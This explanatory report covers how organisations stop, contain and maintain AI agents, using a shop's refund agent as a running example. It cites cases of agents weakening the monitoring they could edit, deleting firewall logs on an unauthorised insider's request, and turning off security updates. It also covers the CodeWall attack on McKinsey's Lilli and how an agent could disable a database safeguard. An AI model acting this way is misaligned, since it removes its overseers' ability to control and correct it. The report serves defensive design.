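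Finally, designers can draw a map of dependencies. They start with the stop command and list what each step requires, then what those things require in turn, including people and their phones. They do the same for the agent's power to act, and compare the two lists. For the shop, suppose both cloud accounts are with the same provider and managers confirm every login with a code sent to one phone:

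| Part | Does the agent need it to pay refunds? | Does the off switch need it? | Does suspending the payment key need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Yes | No | No |
| Payment program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment provider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cloud provider's sign-in service | No, once running | Yes | No |
| The managers' phone | No | Yes | Yes |

If the cloud provider's sign-in service fails, the managers lose the off switch while refunds continue, but they can still suspend the key. If the phone breaks, they lose both stop controls and the agent can keep paying refunds. A second phone would fix this at little cost. The designer put the switch in a separate account but might never have thought about the phone.

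The trade magazine Control Global offers a test for industrial plants that suits such a map. Either system should be able to fail completely while the other still works fully. The main difficulty is finding every dependency. During the AWS outage, some customers of its Redshift database could not run queries even in distant regions, because a defect made Redshift look up users in Northern Virginia. A map drawn from design documents would probably have missed this dependency. A map also goes out of date whenever somebody changes the software, so a company has to keep paying people to check it.

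### When a separate stop control does worse

Separation reduces β, but it can increase q, the chance that the stop control fails for its own reasons. Suppose a company builds a separate control that only 0.5 per cent of dangerous faults would disable. Nobody maintains it, and it fails once in ten uses because of expired passwords and forgotten steps. Harm then occurs 0.1 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1), or about 0.0105, times a year, compared with 0.006 for the built-in control with 5 per cent shared faults. With these numbers, the separate control is safer only if it fails less often than about once in 18 uses.

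Facebook's out-of-band network was also meant as a separate route, but it did not work when engineers needed it. The company regularly practised shutting down a data centre or a whole region, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. Google's restarting programs overloaded their database, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such behaviour is hard to test because the system seldom runs in that state. A built-in control can have the same problem, as Cloudflare found when it used a familiar switch in a new way.

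Extra parts can also interfere with each other. AWS ran three updating programs so that the failure of one would not matter, but an unlucky interaction between two of them caused the outage. Using different equipment for each part reduces the chance of a shared defect, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid this because it adds complexity and gives maintenance staff more chances to make mistakes.

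Built-in controls have their own weakness because people often change the system around them. Control Global estimates that more than 90 per cent of a plant's input and output signals belong to the ordinary control system and fewer than 10 per cent to the safety system. When one system handles both, staff open it far more often than they would open a separate safety system, and each time they could alter a safety function by accident. People probably also change an agent platform's prompts and tools far more often than its stop control.

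Using both types of control can work better than perfecting either one. Suppose the company keeps the built-in control and adds the neglected separate one as a backup. Assume, pessimistically, that any fault that disables the separate control also disables the built-in one, and that the two otherwise fail independently. Harm follows when a fault disables both (0.5 per cent of faults), when it disables only the built-in control and the separate one fails by itself (4.5 per cent × 0.1), or when it disables neither and both fail by themselves (95 per cent × 0.01 × 0.1). These cases make up 1.045 per cent of dangerous faults, so harm occurs about 0.001 times a year. That is close to the figure for a single, fully independent control, even though the backup fails once in ten uses.

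Some plants already combine their ordinary controls with a separate safety system in this way. Kenexis describes industrial heaters that can burst if liquid stops flowing through their tubes. The ordinary control system first turns the burner down to a small flame, which protects the tubes and avoids the long restart after a full shutdown. The separate safety system waits for a set time before it cuts off the fuel. A company could similarly pause an agent through the platform, then revoke its credentials from outside the platform if the agent was still acting a few minutes later.

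### The failure data that exist

The process industries have good records for valves and sensors. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws on 54 facilities run by seven companies, with more than three billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface. Specialists classified some 30,000 maintenance records by hand. There was little operating data for control logic, the part most like software, and the estimates for it rely heavily on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures.

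Data on common-cause failures are scarcer. The nuclear industry began exchanging such data internationally in 1994, but few people elsewhere had studied them systematically, according to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* (2016), the journal version of the Norwegian field study. Before that study, the oil industry based its beta factors mostly on expert judgement and nuclear figures.

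Nothing comparable exists for the stop controls of AI agents. Incident collections record some cases in which an agent did harm, but not how many times people tried to stop one, which control they used or whether it worked. There is also no agreed definition of a failed stop. One company might count a stop as successful when the agent's process ends, and another only when its sub-agents and queued payments have stopped too. The Norwegian researchers had to settle such definitions before counting anything, and still often had to ask plant staff what a brief maintenance note meant.

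To estimate β, companies would have to record every dangerous fault in an agent platform and check whether the stop control was working at that moment, even if nobody needed it. If it was working during 59 such faults in a row, they could be 95 per cent confident that β was below 5 per cent, provided the faults were independent. Showing that β was below 1 per cent would take about 300 faults without a stop-control failure. With one dangerous fault every ten years, the shop would need roughly 590 years to record 59, so only platform providers, or many companies that pool their records, could produce a useful figure. The figure would also go out of date when the software changed, as an agent's measured error rate does.

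## How fast a stop takes effect and what happens to unfinished work

A stop control can work correctly and still take effect too late. The total delay includes the time for a person or monitoring program to detect the fault, for someone to decide to stop the agent, for the command to reach whatever enforces it, and for any actions the agent has already sent to finish.

An agent that makes w writes a second will therefore make about

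w × (detection + decision + delivery)

writes after the fault appears, and the last few may still be on their way when the stop arrives.

Suppose an agent starts entering wrong prices at one write a second. Staff notice after ten minutes and spend five more deciding what to do. By then the agent has made 900 wrong entries. Staff revoke its credential, but the database accepts the agent's current token until it expires. A 60-minute token allows up to 3,600 more writes, for a total of 4,500, while a five-minute token allows up to 300, for a total of 1,200. The actual totals will usually be lower because part of the token's life will have passed when staff act. If the database checked for a stop before every write, the total would stay close to 900, and only faster detection or a faster decision could reduce it further. The shop's monitor compares each hour's payments with a limit, so it could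 take nearly an hour to react. Running it every minute would probably help more than shortening token lifetimes.

The incident at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for a person to act. Ending the agent's process after the first second would probably not have saved the volume either, because Railway had already received the command. An enforcement point has to refuse or delay an action like this.

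Automatic stops are faster but not instant. In *Airlock* (2026), Zhan, Forough and colleagues describe a system they built to halt groups of agents spread over several sites. At the busiest site, the slowest 1 per cent of stop commands took at least about 2.3 seconds.

### Why a revoked credential keeps working

When a program signs in, an identity provider (a service that checks identities and issues credentials) gives it an access token. The token usually contains the program's permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature. A service that receives the token checks the signature and reads everything else from the token itself. It doesn't contact the identity provider, so it can't tell whether an administrator has disabled the account since the token was issued. Disabling the account therefore only stops the program from getting another token.

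Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security firm ERNW, reports that this gap can last up to 90 minutes in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. Microsoft tried issuing shorter-lived tokens but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. Services could also check every token with the identity provider, but Microsoft considers that too expensive.

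Entra instead notifies some services when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions. Microsoft warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. In ERNW's tests, SharePoint and Teams usually refused the old token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services that ERNW could check supported early revocation, which is a bigger problem than the delay. Tokens for the services that support it can also last up to 28 hours, so a missed notice could leave an agent with access for longer than an ordinary token would.

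AI agents usually sign in as software rather than as people, and coverage is even narrower for software. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits early revocation to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for programs.

According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to spread but can take seven or more. Removing an account from a group can take hours, and Microsoft allows up to a day for group membership changes. In an emergency, staff should disable the agent's account instead of removing it from a group.

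Leon measured the delay for API keys, a simpler kind of credential, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In ten trials for the security company Aikido, deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, while Google stated in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google declined to change this, but its service-account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so Google's size does not make the long delay unavoidable. Leon also cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key worked for four seconds, which was still long enough to create new credentials.

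AWS also issues temporary credentials, which last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. An administrator can cancel them early. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this adds a rule that denies every request from sessions that began before the cancellation or within about 30 seconds after it, to allow time for the rule to spread. The rule applies to everyone who uses the same role, and they may lose unsaved work, so an agent should have its own role.

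| What staff do | Delay before it takes effect | Further writes at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google service-account key | About 5 seconds | 5 |
| Cancel the sessions of an AWS role | About 30 seconds allowed | 30 |
| Change a Google access policy | Typically 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more | 120 to 420 or more |
| Revoke an Entra session at a service that supports early revocation | Up to 15 minutes | 900 |
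| Delete a Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | 480 to 1,380 |
| Revoke an Entra session at any other service | Up to 90 minutes | 5,400 |

### What a success message proves

A large system may have many enforcement points, each with its own copy of the permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system with eight, in which two relays each passed revocations to four of these points. The researchers blocked the path from one relay to its four enforcement points. Both relays still confirmed that they had received and stored the revocation, so it looked complete to the sender, but 112 of 225 forbidden calls went through in each of 30 rounds.

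That share follows from the test's design, in which the blocked relay served half of the enforcement points, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail. The test does show that a receipt is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every enforcement point has confirmed it and a separate record shows no further effects during a set period. For the shop, that record is the payment provider's list of money sent.

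The software kits that developers use to build agents can also report a stop too early. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the kit had reported the task cancelled. Five of the kits can pause an action until a person approves it, and in all five, a second action from the same step went ahead during the pause. If a model tried to issue a refund and email the customer in one step, the email could go out while a manager was still considering the refund.

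With real models, the second action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This may be rarer in practice, because the models made their changes one at a time on more natural customer-service tasks. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the kit that every action must pass. The gate added about a millisecond to each write. The shop's payment program serves as such a gate for refunds.

### Flags and leases

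The shop's off switch is a stop flag, a stored value that a program reads before it acts. The flag takes effect only when the program next reads it, so an agent that checks it at the start of a one-hour job could keep working for up to an hour after the manager presses the button.

The short-lived permission described earlier, which lapses unless the stop control renews it, is called a lease. If the connection fails, the renewals stop arriving, the lease lapses and the program stops. A program with a flag keeps running in that case, because it needs to receive a message to stop and no protocol can deliver one to an unreachable enforcement point.

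Suppose the payment program has a five-minute lease, which the stop control renews every minute through the same database that holds the flag. The program keeps the latest expiry time in its own memory.

| Design | If the manager orders a stop | If the database is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, failing open | Refunds stop at the next check | Refunds continue for as long as the outage lasts, even if the manager wants them to stop |
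| Flag, failing closed | Refunds stop at the next check | Refunds stop at once |
| Five-minute lease | Refunds stop within five minutes | Refunds continue for four to five minutes, then stop |

The lease lets the agent keep working through any outage shorter than four minutes and limits how long it can work without supervision. The shop could combine the lease with the flag. The payment program would check the flag before each refund and, if it could not read it, continue only until the lease expired. If the 20 refunds allowed each hour were evenly spaced, the program would make one or two in five minutes. A burst could use the whole hour's allowance, which would cost the shop at most £1,000.

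Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches*, written for Waxell, which sells stop controls, gives another argument for this approach. A lease must be renewed regularly, so if renewal breaks, the agent stops and somebody notices, whereas a fault in a rarely used kill switch can stay hidden until an emergency.

But a program normally renews the lease, so a renewal is evidence that the program is running, not that anyone is watching the agent. A monitor that fails to detect bad refunds will keep renewing the lease. The payment program also needs an accurate clock, because a slow one would extend the lease.

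### Whether to fail closed or open

If the refund agent fails closed, some customers wait for their money. The harm can be much greater elsewhere. If a hospital agent that orders medicines and assigns beds stops whenever a sign-in service is down, wards may run short of medicine and patients may wait for beds, even though nothing was wrong with the agent. In a factory, the same rule could halt a production line because of a fault in an office network.

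People who favour failing open can point out that most outages have nothing to do with the agent, so stopping it does certain harm to prevent an unlikely accident. At the rate assumed earlier, one destructive error in 10,000 tasks, the refund agent has about a 0.2 per cent chance of making one during an hour at full speed. If the error cost the full £1,000, the expected loss would be £2, probably less than the cost of keeping 20 customers waiting.

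That calculation fails if a hijacked agent or an attacker caused the outage, because the chance of harm is then close to one. The £1,000 limit also depends on the order database enforcing the caps, which it did not do in the shop's first design. These numbers justify letting the refund agent continue for a few minutes, but not indefinitely.

CISA and its partners want industrial plants to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. This offers a way out of the dilemma, because operators can stop the AI and keep the service running. The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's output falls below a required level of safety or performance. The hospital could return to a simple program that reorders a medicine when stock falls below a fixed amount, while nurses assign beds from a list.

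A fallback costs money even when nobody uses it. If a clerk needs six minutes for each refund, replacing an agent that handles 20 refunds an hour takes two clerks. The agencies also warn that people who depend on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation, so staff have to practise. Without enough trained people to take over, failing closed stops the service.

### Stopping at once or in order

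Designers of industrial machines also have to decide how abruptly to stop them. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines a category 0 stop as immediately cutting power to the moving parts. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a halt under control and then loses power. A category 0 stop is simpler, but a heavy drum may take longer to stop without power than with the motor braking it. Perez notes that even an escalator can injure riders if it stops suddenly, and that a process plant has to shut down in sequence.

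For the refund agent, a category 0 stop would immediately suspend the payment key and end the agent's process. In a category 1 stop, the software would refuse new tasks, finish or cancel the refund in progress, and then revoke the credentials. This orderly stop suits maintenance or a minor fault. If an attacker controls the agent, an immediate stop is usually better because it gives the attacker less time, even though it leaves more to clean up.

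An orderly stop needs a time limit, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the agent's credentials are revoked even if its work is unfinished. Ordinary software should carry out the steps of the stop, because asking a suspect agent to clean up its own unfinished work would leave it with working credentials for longer.

### Transactions, locks and compensating steps

Database work is the easiest kind to interrupt. If an agent's process ends before sending the commit command for a transaction, the database rolls the transaction back, cancelling its changes and releasing any locks.

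Some ways of stopping the agent can interfere with this. If staff cut the agent's network or freeze its machine, the database may not detect that the connection has closed. It can then keep an order locked while clerks wait to change it. PostgreSQL can end a session that has sat idle inside a transaction for too long, but this setting is off by default. Staff who cut the network should also end the agent's sessions from the database side.

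A rollback cannot cover a job that involves other companies, so the usual technique is a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a series of small transactions, each paired with a compensating step that can undo its effects. Suppose an agent replaces a broken lamp by reserving a new one, booking a courier and refunding the original postage. If the agent stops after booking the courier, software cancels the booking and then returns the new lamp to stock.

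Some steps have no full remedy. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, and the customer may refuse to return the postage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

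Compensating steps also need credentials. If staff revoke the agent's access to the courier's system, the agent can no longer cancel the booking. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) proposes attaching the compensating action to the token that permits the original one, so that a remote agent receives both with the task. The paper calls this claim highly contestable, and one objection is that undoing work belongs in the plan for the job, not in the permission system. More simply, the shop could give a separate program a credential that allows it to cancel bookings but not make them. That credential would still work after staff had revoked all of the agent's credentials.

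Restarting a stopped task can cause further damage by repeating actions. When Khan resumed a paused task in LangGraph, the software reran the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated an action it had already taken. Three other toolkits kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it.

### Sub-agents that keep running

An agent's work can continue after the agent has been stopped. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), an agent makes a reservation with another company and queues a message to complete it. Staff then successfully cancel the task, revoke the agent's token and confirm that its process has ended, but a remote worker process still picks up the message and completes the reservation.

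Zhu and Wang's method blocks only actions that depend on the withdrawn authority, rather than shutting down the remote worker, which may also be doing legitimate work for somebody else. It reports a stop as complete, incomplete or undetermined, and never treats a timeout as success. A company that outsources part of the work may often get "undetermined", because a service that reveals nothing about its queue cannot provide the necessary evidence.

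Zhan and colleagues compared the effects of different stops in a smart-home service running on test machines. A planning agent produced a faulty schedule, and an assistant read it before anyone raised the alarm. When the alarm came, seven wrong commands had already reached a lamp. Blocking the planner's output at that point still let 13 more wrong commands through, because the assistant had stored the error. Stopping the whole team prevented all 13 but shut down the assistant. Blocking every device command also prevented them but halted an unrelated agent that was working correctly.

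Their own system recorded which agents had read which data. It stopped all 13 lamp commands and let the unrelated agent complete its ten. It did much worse in a test with 63 agents. The records reached the central controller more than half a minute late, and only one of 22 runs had no wrong actions after the alarm. For now, a company with many agents may have to stop more of them than it would like.

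### One refund, stopped at three moments

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Suppose the refund agent is refunding the full £40 price of a broken lamp when the manager turns off the switch and has a developer end the agent's process.

If the agent is stopped after calling the refund procedure but before committing the transaction, the database rolls the transaction back and unlocks the order. No money moves, but the agent may already have told the customer to expect £40. Staff need the log kept outside the agent to find that conversation, because the database has no record of the refund.

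If the stop comes just after the database has committed the refund, ending the agent's process does not undo the refund, but the payment program holds it for review because the switch is off. A clerk can then approve the payment or cancel it. If the clerk cancels it, the entry in the refunds table also has to be marked as cancelled, because the procedure adds up earlier refunds and would otherwise count the unpaid £40 and refuse a proper refund later.

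A stop is hardest to handle after the payment program has sent the request but before the provider has replied. Turning off the switch no longer helps, and the shop cannot tell whether the customer has the money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an error message doesn't resolve this, because the provider may have paid before the error occurred. If the program tries again, the customer may be paid twice and receive £80.

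To avoid paying a refund twice, the database gives each refund an identifier before any money moves, and the payment program includes it in the request. A provider that supports duplicate detection will recognise a second request with the same identifier and won't pay it. The agent should not create the identifier, because after a restart it may produce a slightly different request for the same refund.

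Staff can also use the identifier to look up the payment. If they have suspended the payment key, the program can't do this, so a manager has to use the separate login at the provider. If the money has not gone, a clerk can decide whether to send it. If it has gone and the claim was false, the shop can only ask the customer to return the £40.

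## Who may change the AI's instructions, permissions and safeguards

After stopping the refund agent, the shop has to correct whatever went wrong before turning the agent back on. A developer may need to rewrite its instructions, lower a limit or repair the program that watches payments. This work requires maintenance access, which is harder to separate from the agent than a stop control is. The stop control needs only one connection that carries one command, while staff doing maintenance can change almost any part of the system and may do so every week.

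### Control settings are data

Much of what restrains an agent consists of rows in a table or lines in a file. If the shop keeps these settings in the order database, one wrong edit to any of them can do harm:

| Setting | What one wrong edit could do | When somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The agent accepts claims without checking the delivery | When refunds rise |
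| The refund cap | £50 becomes £5,000 | At the first very large refund |
| The table of permissions | The agent can delete orders | When orders disappear |
| The off switch | A stopped agent starts again | When the next refund goes out |
| The list of people to alert | Warnings go to an address nobody reads | After some other fault has done its damage |

A wrong address in the alert list is the hardest of these to find, because the agent keeps working normally and nothing looks different until the monitor sends an alert.

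In 2026, an intruder could apparently have rewritten the instructions of Lilli, the AI platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall, which sells security testing, aimed its own AI agent at Lilli. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which CodeWall published on 9 March, reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database. The agent got in through SQL injection, an older attack in which software runs database commands hidden in a user's input. The same database held Lilli's instructions on how to answer questions, how to cite sources and what to refuse, so an intruder could have changed them with one command, without releasing any new code.

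CodeWall did not report changing any instructions, and described its testing as limited to confirming the flaws. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the instructions, so CodeWall, which has a commercial interest in the story, is the only source for that part. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall mostly described what an intruder could reach and McKinsey's denial covers only client data.

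The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, who saw the entry route as a set of classic software flaws that happened to lead to an AI system. But he also pointed out that an attacker who can edit the AI's instructions can change what the platform tells every employee. CodeWall added that such an edit would leave no trace in the logs. A database that records every change would show the edit, though somebody would still have to look for it.

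### People who maintain the AI

Usually a developer changes an agent's instructions or permissions. The developer may make a mistake, or an intruder may use the developer's account. Failing to remove permissions that an agent no longer needs also causes trouble. In an invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the orders come from a trusted agent.

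The 2017 Triton malware attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant shows how intruders can use a maintenance route to get around the separation between a safety system and other networks. The plant had separate controllers for emergency shutdown, which engineers programmed from a special workstation. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. According to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, they got there through the ordinary control system, which had some connection to the safety system. They then used the engineering workstation to try to reprogram the controllers.

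The controllers had a physical key switch and accepted changes to their programs only when it was in the "program" position, not in "run". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Dragos that the switch was in the "program" position during the attack. The attack would have been much less likely to work with the switch in the "run" position.

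A check inside the controllers saved the plant. When the altered code failed this check, the safety system shut the process down. The company lost production, but nobody was hurt. Jeffries and colleagues write that even then the firm that supported the safety system did not recognise an attack, and that the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

In design, the plant had two separate sets of controllers, as supporters of separate stop controls want, but somebody had left a maintenance connection open. Jeffries and colleagues recommend using program mode only for legitimate changes and sounding an alarm whenever a controller enters it. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, told customers to remove the key and lock it away. A software company can do something similar by requiring a person to touch a small hardware key before any change to an agent's safeguards,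 since an intruder who controls the developer's computer from another country cannot touch it.

### Agents that maintain other systems

Companies also want agents to install updates, free disk space and repair faults. An agent needs wide access for this work and could not do it in the narrow role that suits a refund agent. The patching agent in the agencies' guidance can write to the whole file system of every device it updates. It deletes the firewall logs because an insider asks it to, although the insider is not in the IT group entitled to give such orders.

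This agent lacked two checks it needed, one on whether the person asking may order maintenance and one on whether the maintenance covers the file in question. Installing a patch, for example, requires writing to program folders but not deleting logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The same guidance describes an agent that does harm without any attacker. Its owner tells it to keep a system running as much as possible, and it turns off security updates because they require restarts. This is harder to block than deleting logs, because an agent that schedules updates has to be able to postpone one. The owner could set a limit outside the agent, such as a maximum delay of seven days, after which another program installs the update.

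An agent that patches every server will also patch the one that runs its own stop control, unless somebody excludes that server. Excluding it protects the stop control from the agent's mistakes, but a person must then install the updates by hand. If that person forgets, the server becomes easy for intruders to break into.

### Agents that maintain their own safeguards

Coding agents often work on software that includes the checks meant to restrain them. A project may keep its tests, monitoring settings and release rules with its other files, and an agent allowed to fix the program can usually edit all of them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine coding work had weakened monitoring they could edit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

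Database permissions can make this problem difficult to avoid. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to add a column for gift messages to its orders table. In PostgreSQL, changing a table's structure takes the authority of the table's owner. The owner can also turn off the rule that limits the refund agent to one customer's orders:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_note text;
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
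```

PostgreSQL has no ordinary permission that lets an agent add the column without also letting it remove the safeguard. The agent could remove it by mistake, on a stranger's instructions or because the safeguard made one of its tests fail.

The shop can avoid giving the agent this authority by having it write the commands to a file. A separate release program, which uses the owner's account, runs the file after a person has approved it. The reviewer might miss one dangerous line among 300 harmless ones, so the release program should also search for commands that affect permissions, row rules or monitoring and request a second reviewer when it finds any. The list of commands to search for is also a safeguard, so it has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

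### A safer maintenance connection

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several parts of this arrangement, including signed instructions, credentials issued only when needed, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. Two-person approval and emergency accounts that trigger an alarm when used are older security practices. Saltzer and Schroeder included two-person approval in their 1975 list of principles as "separation of privilege" and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open.

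The shop would start by moving the agent's instructions and the alert list from the order database to the separate cloud account that already holds the off switch. The program that runs the agent could read these settings but not change them. The refund cap would stay in the database, inside the stored procedure that enforces it, but only the release program could replace that procedure.

To change the instructions, a developer submits a new version and a second person reviews it. The release program then adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the file with a secret key. The program that runs the agent checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one character. If McKinsey's platform had made such a check, an intruder who rewrote the instructions in the database would have triggered an error message instead of changing the AI's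 behaviour unnoticed. When a check fails, the shop's program can keep using the last signed version and alert a manager.

A signature does not show that a file is current. Last year's instructions still carry a valid signature, so an intruder or a restored backup could bring back a version with a loophole that the shop has since closed. The signed file therefore needs a version number, and the program should refuse any file with a lower number than the last one it accepted. To return to an older text, the shop has to sign it again under a new number. A signature also does not show whether the reviewer read the change carefully.

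When a repair requires direct access to the live system, a developer requests it, a second person approves the request, and the sign-in service issues a credential that expires after an hour. A thief who steals the developer's password would also have to deceive the second person to get in.

In case the second person is asleep or the sign-in service is down, the shop keeps one emergency account that works without either. Its password stays in a sealed envelope or on a hardware key in a safe, and any use of the account immediately sends a message to every manager. The account must not be able to edit the list of people who receive that message. The message doesn't prevent misuse, but it makes misuse hard to hide. After each use, the shop changes the password and reviews everything the user did.

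All other changes should be reviewed before they take effect. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises guidance that calls for human review only after an agent has worked alone for a certain time or made a certain number of requests, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. The article promotes its author's own list of 48 controls, but the objection is sound for permissions, because an agent that widens its own access can use it immediately.

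The ban on agents changing their own privileges has to cover indirect changes. An agent might create a sub-agent with wider permissions, or ask a colleague's agent to make the change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want any authority that one agent grants another to expire at a set time, with a record of who granted it. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an agent could avoid review by classifying a risky change as routine.

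### Slower repairs and workarounds

These measures delay repairs. If a review takes 30 minutes while the refund agent pays false claims at its limit of £1,000 an hour, the delay can cost the shop £500. To reduce this loss, the shop could let a clerk who may already pause refunds also lower the limit, but require two people to raise it or restart the agent. The clerk could then pause refunds during the review, which would delay about ten customers' refunds by half an hour but prevent the agent from paying more false claims.

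Pausing an AI agent that orders a hospital's medicines could disrupt their supply. Unless staff can take over the ordering, the hospital would need more people on duty who can approve repairs.

Small organisations will find the two-person rule hardest to follow. If the shop has one developer and two managers, nobody can approve a change when one manager is on holiday and the other is ill. The managers may also be unable to judge a change to a stored procedure, so their approval would show little more than that the developer asked for it. The shop could pay an outside developer to review such changes, but that person would then know something about its controls.

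Staff may also work around controls that slow them down. A developer who has waited two days for access may keep a copy of the credential, or use the emergency account for ordinary work so often that managers stop reading its alarms. Surveys offer only indirect evidence of this, because they ask about unapproved AI tools, not maintenance. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 31% of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies said unapproved tools were in use, in a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, apparently for the consultancy Avanade. One healthcare manager in Canada admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risks, and said "blocking access doesn't work".

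In the same survey, 87 per cent of respondents wanted faster approval for AI projects, and 91 per cent of those people also wanted more effective controls. These wishes are compatible if most of the delay comes from queues and unclear responsibility, and 37 per cent of respondents reported that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. A company can shorten a queue without weakening the review, for instance by naming the people who approve changes and promising an answer within an hour.

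Help Net Security also reports that 25 per cent of companies that had introduced AI quickly could no longer see, control or track their agents' permissions. The article gives no figure for slower companies, so speed may not be the cause. But a company needs to know an agent's current permissions before it can review a change to them.

### Why a stop control needs regular tests

A stop control can fail without visible signs, for example when a manager leaves the company with the only hardware key. Staff therefore have to test it on a schedule, as plant operators do with shutoff valves.

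Let λ be the number of hidden failures a year and τ the time between tests in years. As with those valves, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The chance that the stop control is broken when somebody needs it is therefore approximately

λτ / 2.

Suppose a stop control develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, so that λ is 0.1:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the stop is broken |
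|---|---|
| One year | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| Three months | 1.25%, or 1 in 80 |
| One month | 0.4%, or 1 in 240 |
| One week | 0.1%, or about 1 in 1,000 |

The approximation holds only when λτ is small. If nobody has tested this control for five years, it has a 39 per cent chance of being broken. In the earlier comparison, the neglected separate control was safer than the built-in one only if it failed less often than about once in 18 uses. With this fault rate, yearly tests would barely meet that limit, while monthly tests would meet it easily.

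The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault and that somebody repairs it at once. If the monthly test misses one fault in ten because staff press the button without checking whether the agent's sub-agents have stopped, the missed faults accumulate at 0.01 a year. Over five years, the control would be broken about 2.9 per cent of the time on average, seven times the figure in the table. Making the test more thorough would help much more than running it every week.

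Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" that would cover such cases. In the drill, the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and has no work still running. The article recommends running the drill before giving agents any access, and running it with agents that work as a team. It cites the hacking test in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed what they could do together.

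The shop could hold its drill at a quiet hour each month. A manager asks the agent for a £1 refund on a test order, turns off the switch before the payment goes out, and checks the payment provider's own records to confirm that no money has moved. The manager then turns the switch back on, suspends the payment key through the separate login and tries again. Somebody records how long each step takes. If the drill lasts 15 minutes, it delays about five genuine refunds. Every few months, staff should also restore a backup to a spare server and confirm that this does not affect the switch.

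Few organisations seem to have reached this standard, but the evidence comes from surveys, and most of the sponsors sell related products. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). Among organisations with AI in production, 23 per cent had never tested their means of terminating an agent. The other 77 per cent may not test it regularly, since a single test two years ago would count. The report puts the share of organisations with a kill switch at 30 per cent in some places and 21 per cent in others. The larger figure refers to a formal, documented capability, and the smaller may refer to an automatic one, but Kiteworks uses the same name for both.

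ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Security, another vendor, surveyed more than 380 professionals and found that only 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Most of the rest had to intervene by hand or take the whole application offline. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, paid for a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports that 68 per cent of those in the UK thought it would take more than 24 hours to identify a rogue agent and limit its effects. That estimate includes detection time, so it is weak evidence about the stop control itself.

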